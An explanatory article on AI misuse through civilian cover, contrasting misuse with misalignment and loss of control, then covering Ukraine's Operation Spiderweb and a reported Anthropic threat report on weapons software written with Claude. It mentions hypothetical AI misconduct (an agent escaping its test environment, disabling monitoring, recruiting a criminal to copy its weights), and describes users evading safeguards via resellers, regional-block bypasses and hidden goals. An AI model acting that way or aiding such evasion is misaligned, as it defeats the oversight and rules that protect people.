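# Malicious use of AI behind civilian businesses: hidden military work, attempts to seize power, and how misuse differs from loss of control

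## Misuse, loss of control and the use of businesses as cover

Malicious use of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Much of it passes through ordinary commerce, because the companies that build the most capable models sell them as commercial services. Customers register, pay and send instructions through a chat window or a programming interface, and the company sees a name, a payment and a stream of requests. A state, a criminal group or an extremist movement can use civilian cover, which is an ordinary business, job, product or customer account that hides who is acting or for what purpose. People used such cover long before AI, to buy goods as well as services.

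AI agents create a newer difficulty. These are AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions, such as running code, with little human input at each step. When an agent does damage, investigators have to ask whether anyone ordered it and, if so, who. The terms for the possible answers overlap, and authors define them differently.

### Misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks

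*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sorts the risks by who, if anyone, means harm. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that match highly skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the system to do something harmful, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets its help to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In an accident, which the paper calls a mistake, a short run of outputs causes harm that the system did not know would follow, as when an agent in charge of a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems,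 where no single party is at fault and no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually wide sense. They say a system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. A loan-scoring program with a learned bias against a minority group therefore counts as misaligned, even if it is not plotting anything. By contrast, a chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake, because the cause of the harm lies in circumstances it had not been told about.

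The division groups risks by their remedies. A company can guard against malicious users by vetting customers, restricting access and monitoring requests. Guarding against a misaligned model requires better training and oversight, and the company can also handle the model as a security team handles an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, out of the company's computers.

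The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science that experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on. It instead divides risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability as well as loss of control. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, arise from widespread deployment across society and are close to what Shah and colleagues call structural risks. The report defines misalignment as a propensity to act in conflict with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole.

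The two schemes differ on the developer's role, which matters for concealed use. If misuse means harm against the developer's intent, it excludes a state that trains its own model for repression and a customer whose harmful project the developer has approved. Bengio and colleagues' broader definition includes both. It does not include a customer who breaks the provider's rules by lying about its identity or location but has not yet harmed anyone. Cases of civilian cover require a definition that does, so misuse here means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm or to do what its provider or the law forbids.

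Reducing misalignment does not by itself reduce misuse, and may increase it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an aligned AGI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. The intuition is that a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who gives a false name. They argue that alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect, and propose limiting the risk through robustness, technical controls on AI systems and, above all, good governance. Their argument is philosophical, concerns future systems and does not rest on measured rates of misuse.

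### What people mean by loss of control

Loss of control has no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the definitions in the AI literature and found too little consensus among them. It then searched defence, aviation and nuclear power for a definition that policymakers could borrow, but found none ready to use.

Definitions of loss of control differ partly in how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues require that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a less demanding definition, quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, in which humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of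 Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets the threshold at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment and works on outside computers for two days before engineers cut it off. The engineers lost control for those two days under the Code's definition, but probably not under that of Bengio and colleagues, since they found a way to regain it.

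Authors also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by disabling the software that monitors it. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the system's judgement, and oversight weakens even though the system does not resist it. Shah and colleagues place unintended active loss under misalignment and gradual, passive loss under structural risks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead divides cases into adversarial ones, in which an advanced system seeks to undermine control, and accidental ones, which include long over-dependence on AI and groups of agents that interact too fast for anyone to intervene. It separates them because accidental cases need something like a circuit breaker, while adversarial ones need a response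 that can escalate.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most definitions of loss of control concern control over the AI system, while people care about control over their own affairs. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry, and people could similarly keep command of every machine and fail to get what they need. So humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and systems far short of superhuman intelligence can cause this.

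This definition seems right about what is at stake, but it is not much help in classifying incidents. Under it, a hospital whose records criminals have encrypted has lost control of its affairs, even if a person ordered every step of the attack. Misuse is easier to distinguish if loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The two can still overlap because, as Bengio and colleagues note, somebody could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that such control is wrong. Classifying a real incident therefore takes evidence about what people ordered and what they could still stop, a test that is applied below to two intrusions in which AI did most of the work. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their strict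 sense, but their evidence ends before December 2025 and so does not cover the incidents of 2026.

### What civilian cover offers

A business used as cover can obtain services and goods that a supplier would refuse to a sanctioned army or a known criminal. It also provides an innocent explanation for requests that would otherwise look alarming. Because the business deals with the supplier in the real customer's place, a ban or an arrest falls on somebody else.

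*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a request that the company's automated filter for dangerous biology blocked in May 2026. The request was for help with a grant application for research into mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better able to evade the immune system. Anthropic traced it to a reseller platform, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. The platform served dozens of life-science researchers, many with both civilian and military affiliations, in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service. It routed their traffic through US infrastructure to get round the regional block and used a channel that retained no data. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically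 passed it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities.

The application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, this mismatch made Anthropic think the research was less innocent. The mismatch is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since research of this kind can also lead to vaccines and treatments, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot know the ultimate purpose. Anthropic also withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and the country, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

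Reselling is one of five forms that civilian cover takes.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | A registered firm carries on a visible trade and hides the party that controls it or the work it does | The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo, which made the nerve agent sarin, bought chemicals through companies it controlled |
| Private contractor | A real firm does the work, and its client stays out of sight | A spyware vendor develops a surveillance tool on its own AI account for a government agency |
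| Intermediary or reseller | A trader obtains a product or service and passes it on to a customer the supplier never meets | The platform that carried virologists' requests to Claude |
| Employee under a false identity | A person takes a genuine job under another name and gains wages, equipment and access | North Korean programmers work remotely for foreign companies that believe they have hired somebody else |
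| Hijacked customer account | An intruder uses the login or access key of a customer whom the provider already trusts | A thief sends requests with a stolen key, and the provider's records show the key's owner |

The forms differ in how much the visible party knows. The managers of a front company usually know its real purpose. A contractor normally knows who its client is, but not always what the client will do with the product. A reseller may have deliberately avoided asking questions. The employer of a false worker and the owner of a stolen account are victims, and an investigator who looks no further will accuse the wrong people. Actors can also combine the forms, for instance by registering a front company and then buying through a reseller.

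### What AI changes

A concealed operation has traditionally needed people such as engineers, translators and bookkeepers. The organiser has to find, pay and trust them, and any of them may later talk to the police or a journalist. Shah and colleagues point out that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. Having fewer recruits means fewer witnesses, and fewer of the wage payments, messages and quarrels that tend to expose such operations. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power with AI in place of human supporters.

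Shah and colleagues add that AI can give one user expertise and something like a large workforce, that it may help people evade surveillance, and that the institutions that normally deter serious harm take time to adapt. These are arguments about mechanisms, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that AI may also help investigators counter evasion, so the balance is unclear.

The provider of a hosted AI service can observe how it is used, because every request passes through the provider's computers. Anthropic could describe its cases only because it could examine activity on its own service. An operator can avoid this monitoring by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can use such models outside monitored environments, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. Whichever model an operator uses, somebody still has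 to buy any explosives, laboratory supplies or vehicles the plan requires.

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In an experiment, researchers can measure uplift by giving AI to some participants and withholding it from others. A real operation has no such comparison group, so any figure for its uplift depends on an estimate of what the same people would have achieved without AI.

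### Concealed and open military use

Armed forces also buy AI openly. The US Department of Defense, for instance, announced in 2025 that it had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Employees, legislators and the public may dispute such contracts, and the uses they permit may do great harm, but the provider knows its customer and can negotiate terms or decline. When the use is concealed, the provider has agreed to serve a different customer, or the same customer for a different purpose. A ministry, for example, may hold a cloud account in its own name but hide from the provider what it stores and analyses there. Many AI products are dual-use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military or harmful purposes, so a provider can often tell little from an order about how the customer intends to use the product.

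Whether a concealed use is also malicious is a judgement, and states disagree on it. Shah and colleagues cite an older definition of malicious use based on "an aim to undermine the security of another individual, organization or collective". Read literally, this definition covers every army at war. When Ukraine launched drones at Russian air bases from civilian trucks in June 2025, its government presented the attack as a legitimate military operation and Russia's government called it terrorism. Such cases belong in a study of civilian cover because of their method and the quality of the evidence, whatever one thinks of the cause. Published cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because operations that were never exposed are missing from the public record. Anthropic also states that the cases it publishes are its most notable and novel ones and do not represent typical misuse.

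## Drones hidden in civilian trucks: Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, June 2025

Operation Spiderweb was a covert attack on Russian bomber bases by the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU). Its agents brought small drones into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins and hired civilian drivers to haul the cabins close to the airfields. Ukraine was defending itself against a full-scale invasion and aimed at military aircraft. A senior NATO official said the bombers destroyed in the attack had launched more than 3,000 cruise missiles at Ukraine. The operation shows how civilian cover works, but including it here does not imply that Ukraine misused AI.

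### Preparation inside Russia

Vasyl Maliuk, who then led the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), said that preparation began in November 2023 and took a year and a half. According to Online.UA's *The SSU shared new details of the unique special operation "Web"*, only the president and a limited group of SBU staff knew of it. In *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*, an interview published by the SBU, Maliuk said that 150 drones were delivered into Russia.

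The operation used a haulage business in Chelyabinsk, a city near the Ural Mountains, as cover. Telegram channels close to Russia's security services named the owner of the lorries as Artem Timofeev, a 37-year-old born in Ukraine who had reportedly opened the firm in October 2024. On the evening of the attack, security forces raided a warehouse in the city where the agents had reportedly stored the drones, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian warehouse reportedly storing Ukrainian drones raided by security forces* (2025). Russian state media said Timofeev and his wife had already left for Kazakhstan.

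The business combined a front company with ordinary subcontracting. The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026) reports that Timofeev formally employed some of the drivers, while others knew him only as a customer who needed freight moved.

### What the drivers knew

*Caught in the web* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, traced five drivers, all men from Chelyabinsk in their late forties to early sixties. Two of them, Mikhail Ryumin and Vasily Pytikov, heard about the job from someone at a truck stop. They spent two months repairing the second-hand lorries for 50,000 roubles (about $600) a month before their first run. Ryumin's wife said that the travel papers were in order and that she saw the cabin he was to deliver. A fellow driver who had hauled similar cabins for years said that they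 normally travel sealed, so a driver would have no reason to look inside. When Ryumin's lorry broke down on the way, he rang his employer for repair money, who said he was in China.

On 1 June, a bang woke Ryumin in his parked cab, and he saw drones rising from his load. He rang his wife, who told him to call the police. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, then arrested him. Russia charged the surviving drivers with terrorism, and Ryumin's lawyer told the family that he faced ten years to life in prison.

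Relatives and colleagues have an obvious reason to call the men innocent, but Ukraine's president and Russian prosecutors, whose interests are opposed, have since supported them too. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the drivers did not know what they were carrying. In September 2026, Russia's Prosecutor General's Office refused to approve the indictment. The Insider reports that a deputy prosecutor general found no direct evidence of guilt in a file of more than 90 volumes and judged the circumstantial evidence too weak for a trial. The Moscow City Court released the four men on 16 September. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that the case remains open and that the men must stay in Moscow and may not contact one another or use the internet.

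### The launch and the damage

The SBU opened the cabin roofs remotely on 1 June 2025, while the lorries stood at petrol stations and roadside stops. The drones attacked four bases: Olenya in the Arctic north, Belaya in Siberia, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in central Russia. Belaya is about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. A fifth lorry, bound for the Ukrainka base in the Far East, caught fire and exploded on the road, killing Pytikov. Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, 33 fewer than Maliuk's total of 150. The difference is roughly one lorry's share, so it may be the load lost with Pytikov's lorry, though this is an inference.

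The SBU claimed that the attack hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. Two US officials gave Reuters a much lower count, according to Daily Sabah's *US suggests Kyiv drone ops hit fewer Russian planes than claimed* (2025). A NATO official quoted in Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Spiderweb' operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) gave a figure close to the SBU's. Two days after the attack, the daily update from Ukraine's General Staff listed fewer Russian losses than the SBU had claimed, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia lost 12 aircraft, Ukraine's military claims* (2025). Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, drew on foreign officials' statements and on analysts' study of satellite images and video.

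| Who made the estimate | Hit or damaged | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU and Zelensky | 41 | About half, beyond repair |
| Ukraine's General Staff | Not given | 12 "lost" |
| Senior NATO official | 40 | At least 10–13 |
| Two US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Liang | Not given | 12: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane |

Most estimates put the number of destroyed aircraft at ten to thirteen, and Zelensky's "half" is the outlier. Sources still disagree about how many more the drones damaged. Liang found no sign in the imagery that the attack destroyed any Tu-160, Russia's most modern strategic bomber, although Ukraine said it had attacked some. All the aircraft confirmed as destroyed were at Belaya and Olenya, which matches Russia's admission that aircraft burned in those two regions. Russia's claim to have repelled the attack at Ivanovo is harder to accept,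 because Ukraine released video of drones landing on two radar planes there.

Russian investigators put the loss at 2 billion roubles, or $23.7 million, about one three-hundredth of Ukraine's figure. The two sides are almost certainly measuring different things. Russia no longer builds these bombers, so their value on paper may be far less than the cost of replacing what they could do.

### What AI did

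Many accounts call the drones "AI-guided", which can mean human steering with computer help, automatic flight along a stored route, or software trained to recognise an aircraft.

People did much of the flying. Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, and an SBU source told Kyiv Post that operators controlled the drones remotely in real time. Janes, a defence-intelligence company, concluded from a published screen image that the control software was following preset points. It judged that operators then probably took manual control to reach particular aircraft.

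The SBU added that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off automatically at the target. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) credits this ability to an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. Following a stored route does not require machine learning, so by "artificial intelligence" the SBU may mean little more than an autopilot. The SBU did not say how many drones finished the flight this way.

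The most striking claim about the drones, that their AI was trained to recognise targets, has the weakest support. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* repeats a statement by the outlet Clash Report that Ukrainian military intelligence had scanned Russian bombers and trained AI to recognise them and dive at them. Other Ukrainian reports said this work took place at an aviation museum that keeps a bomber of the same type. National Security Journal reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher on AI in Ukraine, thought recognition software most likely helped the drones find weak points on the aircraft. Commentary on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua describes the AI as a co-pilot and says an operator made the final decision to strike in most cases. *Operation Spiderweb*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, goes further and infers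 from one drone's movements on video that a machine was steering it. This is weak evidence because the SBU chose which footage to release and stabilising software can make a human pilot's flying look mechanical.

Published images support the claim of preset flight, and the accounts agree that people piloted the drones remotely. Only Ukrainian statements support the claims that some drones completed their attacks after losing contact and that engineers trained a model on real bombers. No one has proven that any drone struck an aircraft without a person choosing the target or steering at the end.

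### Ruses, perfidy and civilian disguise

The law of war lets armies deceive each other. The Hague Regulations of 1907, quoted in *I Spy* (Articles of War, 2025), expressly permit ruses of war. Camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are standard examples.

Under the usual definition, given in Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, a fighter commits perfidy by leading the enemy to believe that they are legally entitled to protection or legally obliged to give it, intending to betray that belief. Examples include waving a white flag to lure the enemy into the open and then shooting, or posing as a civilian to get close enough to kill. The ban on perfidy protects civilians as well as soldiers, because if fighters regularly attack in civilian dress, their enemies will start treating every civilian as a threat.

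A breach also requires the attacker to kill or injure an enemy through the betrayal or, for states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to capture one. Destroying equipment is not enough. Civilian disguise is therefore unlawful when it is the means to one of these prohibited results, but it can be lawful when it only moves a weapon or hides a plan. Agents who work in disguise behind enemy lines still risk trial as spies.

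The fullest legal analysis of the operation is *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025), published on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog at the US Military Academy. It finds that the targets were clearly lawful, since bombers and air bases are military by nature. It also finds the law surprisingly permissive about using civilian objects, such as the lorries, cabins and petrol stations in this operation. Soldiers who drive off in an abandoned van break no targeting rule, but the van becomes a military objective that the enemy may attack. The US, Canadian and New Zealand military manuals all assume that armies will use civilian objects in this way.

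Other lawyers have argued that such use can amount to perfidy, as the same article acknowledges. In support of this view, guards have reason to leave a civilian-looking lorry alone, and an attack launched from it betrays their trust. The US Defense Department's manual lists "feigning civilian status and then attacking" as an example of perfidy. But that example concerns killing or wounding, and Russia's defence ministry reported no casualties among military or civilian staff, so the perfidy argument looks weak on the published facts.

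The perfidy case against Ukraine would be stronger if the law also punished attempts, as *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) proposes. An attacker could then be guilty even if nobody died. A prosecutor would still have to show that Ukraine meant to use the disguise to kill people, and the evidence suggests that it planned to attack aircraft.

Ukraine's treatment of the drivers is harder to defend than its use of their lorries. The law protects civilians much more strongly than objects, and Ukraine involved five civilians in an attack without their consent. One died and four spent more than a year in prison. The Articles of War analysis raises the possibility of human shielding but does not explore it. The concept does not fit perfectly, because a shield works by making the enemy hold fire for fear of hitting civilians, and Russia did not know there was anything to fire at. But the lorries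 also reportedly exploded after the launch, apparently by design, and at least one driver had been asleep in his cab minutes before.

Two other disputes concern the alleged use of civilian disguise in attacks on people. Israeli forces reportedly wore civilian clothes and used civilian vehicles in a hostage rescue at Nuseirat in Gaza in June 2024. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, argued that this may have been perfidy, according to *Fighting Irregular Wars* (2025) from the US think tank FPRI. MyBaseGuide, a website for US service members, cites a New York Times report that the US military feigned civilian status in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean. The result required for perfidy is much easier to show in attacks on people than in an attack on parked bombers.

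### Israel's drone base in Iran

Israel reportedly used a similar method when it attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, twelve days after Spiderweb. Israeli officials told journalists that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled explosive drones into Iran well beforehand and set up a base for them near Tehran. They said the agents used the drones that night against missile launchers aimed at Israel.

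Both operations put short-range drones inside the enemy's air defences before the attack began. Israel's drones supported a large air campaign, while Ukraine's were the whole attack. Named drivers, a Russian court case and satellite images document Spiderweb, but the account of the base in Iran comes mainly from officials of the service that ran it. That account contains much less detail about which civilians, if any, helped unknowingly.

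### What the operation needed from people

Spiderweb depended on human work at every stage. Agents lived under cover in Russia, ran a business, paid wages and assembled weapons in a warehouse. Drivers repaired lorries and delivered loads across several time zones. According to Zelensky, more than a hundred pilots then flew the drones.

Greater autonomy would first remove the pilots and the radio link that a defender can jam or trace, but the technology was not yet in general use. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning could navigate or lock on to a target, but generally still needed an operator to identify it and could not adapt to new conditions alone. Swarm software, which Russian developers have worked on, would further reduce the need for operators by letting drones coordinate with one another. Removing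 pilots would also remove the people who could call off a strike if they saw a fuel truck's crew beside the aircraft.

Self-driving lorries would spare innocent drivers, but they would also remove a chance of discovery. Any of the five drivers could have opened a cabin, talked about an odd employer or called the police a day earlier.

Making the drones autonomous would not help anyone smuggle explosives across a border or keep a false business running for months. Chatham House warns that versions of all the technologies used are available to non-state actors, who may copy parts of the operation. Buying the drones would be far easier for them than building the network of human agents that placed them, and none of the published claims about AI in Spiderweb concerns that network.

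## Weapons software written on commercial AI accounts in Yemen, Russia and China

Guided weapons depend on software as much as on motors and explosives, and few specialists can write it. Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 describes four operations that used its Claude models on commercial accounts to write such software, or documents for a weapons programme. One was in Yemen, one in Russia and two in China. Anthropic assigns a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number to each person or group it has identified as acting maliciously.

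According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic presents this as a new form of misuse, covering conventional weapons, such as guns, missiles, armed drones and bombs, and the systems that aim and control them. Anthropic counted six weapons cases in all. In the other two, customers used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons and to procure dual-use goods for Russian buyers.

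Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic instead read the customers' requests, so it has detailed evidence of what they asked for but much less evidence of who they were and what they did offline. All four cases count as misuse because people directed the work and Anthropic's usage policy forbids weapons design.

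Anthropic does not describe a front company in any of these cases. The customer account served as cover, along with whatever its holder said or left out about the work.

### A missile and rocket cell in northern Yemen

GTG-87001, a cell in northern Yemen, ran three programmes to develop a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missile designs called R2000. One R2000 variant included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

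According to Anthropic, the members used Claude Code, its programming tool, in place of human software engineers. They ran several instances of Claude at once and divided the work among them as the head of a small engineering team would. One instance wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the code. The instances produced software for steering and stabilising a flying vehicle and for simulating its flight. The members hid their goals and the products the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through.

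The guided rocket got furthest, reaching a test firing. Within hours, members of the cell asked Claude why it had failed, so Anthropic thinks the test was unsuccessful. Outlook India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software?* describes simulation and modelling for the ballistic missile but no launch. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put any working weapon into service. It banned the accounts, but the cell had already built offline simulation tools that did not need Claude.

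Anthropic places the cell in northern Yemen but does not name it. The Houthis, an armed movement aligned with Iran, control most of that territory. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz writes that the context makes clear the report means the Houthis. The Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* is more careful, noting that Anthropic did not say whether the actors were Houthis. Volz's inference is reasonable, since an independent group would struggle to test-fire rockets there unnoticed. It is still a journalist's inference, although Outlook India's headline states it as fact.

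### A freelance drone team in Russia

GTG-27005 set out to build a swarm of first-person-view (FPV) kamikaze drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally flies into a target by watching video from an onboard camera. The team started the project, which it called DronDoc or Serafim, in mid-May 2026.

The team used Claude Code to write and test software that would coordinate the drones, steer them in the final approach and locate enemy drone operators. A small onboard language model would determine whether a drone attacked, observed or returned. Anthropic says this model could choose targets, from categories that included "person", and order a detonation without a human decision. Nobody has shown that any drone in Spiderweb chose its own target.

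The team intended the swarm for the war in Ukraine. It trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, labeled what the footage showed as "enemy" or "friendly", and exempted Russian systems from attack. Its demonstrations repeatedly used a strike point in eastern Ukraine's Donetsk Oblast. Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, so it is unknown how often it would have mistaken civilians for soldiers.

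The work got as far as simulation and tests on real circuit boards. The swarm was designed to be able to kill without human approval, but Anthropic does not describe it flying, so nobody has demonstrated that ability in flight.

Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team and found that eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. The simplest explanation is that the members were real freelancers who also took on a weapons project, which fits Anthropic's description of a team that mixed civilian and military work. The freelance work could also have been deliberate camouflage. A provider looking at any one of those eight accounts would have seen nothing wrong. The team also bypassed the service's block on users in Russia.

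Anthropic assesses that the actors were probably freelancers, not a Russian state entity, and that they had ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that finances military research. Anthropic could not verify this claim. If it is true, the team was a private contractor with the state as its hidden client. But freelancers have a motive to exaggerate their backing, for instance to impress a customer or partner. The Straits Times reported that the Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to questions about the allegations.

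### An anti-torpedo proposal for the Chinese navy

GTG-17001 used Claude mainly for documents. The actor was working on a weapon that protects ships by intercepting torpedoes. The project needed a specification for the weapon's fire-control system, the logic that aims it and times its response. A Chinese defence manufacturer had to approve the specification before the project could move to certification and operational testing.

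Claude also helped the actor produce a technical proposal of more than 200 pages in Chinese and a slide deck for executives. After each draft, the actor told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next version. The actor also had Claude use public information to compare the system with US anti-torpedo and anti-submarine programmes, and had it build parts of the fire-control software, along with a plan for testing them.

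The actor claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector. This was consistent with the subject of the requests and disguised the actor's location, which mattered because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. But a US manufacturer has little reason to write a Chinese-language proposal for the People's Liberation Army Navy. The work would have been prohibited even if the claim had been true, because Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons design regardless of the customer's nationality.

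Anthropic assesses that the actor was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but says it cannot attribute the activity to a specific entity. It does not report whether anyone approved the specification or bought the system. The case is misuse because it broke Anthropic's rules, not because of the type of weapon, since an anti-torpedo weapon is defensive and American companies do the same kind of work for the US Navy.

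### Air-defence suppression software with targets in Taiwan

GTG-17002, an actor in China, used Claude to build working software for planning electronic warfare, which uses radio and radar signals to detect, jam or deceive an opponent's equipment. The actor wrote about 16 modules over 12 versions. The software analysed the opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications. It estimated how well jamming would work, ranked the targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights across a campaign of several days. It also modelled the reach of air-defence missiles comparable to the American Patriot and THAAD systems.

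Partway through, the actor changed the simulation's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. They included a command bunker, an early-warning radar, major air bases, and air-defence batteries armed with Patriot missiles and Taiwan's own Tien Kung missiles. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never renounced using force to take it.

Anthropic describes no cover story in this case. It assesses that the actor was a defence researcher in China, and says account data and content flagged by its safeguards indicated links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* rightly points out that Anthropic does not say the army used Claude. A researcher with links to a military academy could be a contractor, a student or an employee working without orders. According to The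 Straits Times, China's foreign ministry said that it was not aware of the report and opposed smears against the country, which does not address the evidence.

The scenario shows what the actor was thinking about, but not that anyone ordered an attack or that commanders used the software. Armed forces also simulate wars they may never fight. Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of reporting by The Telegraph, describes a similar simulation that a different Chinese developer, the AI start-up BladeAI, put on its website. It also sets out an attack on Taiwan, first on an early-warning radar, then on Patriot batteries and two air bases. BladeAI had advertised its target-identification module for sale to a Chinese military academy, then removed the references. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic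 Studies, a think tank, told The Telegraph that the simulation was no great surprise, because Western armed forces use simulation technology too. Nothing published connects BladeAI with GTG-17002.

### Tests of targeting and drone software

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on the same day as the threat report, presents tests by the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies what dangerous users could do with AI models. Some tests concern targeting, the intelligence work of identifying and locating people, and others concern software for drones. The team tested four Claude models and open-weight models from Chinese developers, chiefly Kimi K3.

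The first targeting test used invented social-media posts from fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. The team scored the models with F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a model's answers that were right and R is the share of the right answers that it found. Claude Mythos Preview did best on both parts, and Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts except on the hardest samples. Reading a typical sample of about 37,000 words would take a person about two and a half hours, while Mythos Preview finished its full assessment in about 11 minutes.

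In another test, models had only the image to work out where each of 6,000 real photographs was taken. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses fell within 37 kilometres of the right place, and nearly a quarter within one kilometre. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess the location of street scenes, had a median error of 151 kilometres in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could move around in them.

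Models also tried to find the home areas of 1,697 Twitter users, using a search tool and a week of each user's posts. Median errors ranged from 20 to 31 kilometres, and the Chinese models did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 or slightly better. At least one model placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home. Most of those 135 had revealed their location by naming a street, a venue or a student hall. The team attributed 23 of the successes mostly to luck.

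In the drone tests, each model wrote flight software for a simulated quadcopter and revised it after seeing the results of each test flight, over a fixed number of flights. The main task was to hit a vehicle that the team had marked for the drone at the start. In another task, the drone dropped weights on a target, and the team counted flights with a median miss within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

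| Model | Hits on a parked, easily seen vehicle | Hits on a vehicle at road speed | Hits across all nine settings | Flights with drops within 5 m of a slowly moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | 76% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | Under half |

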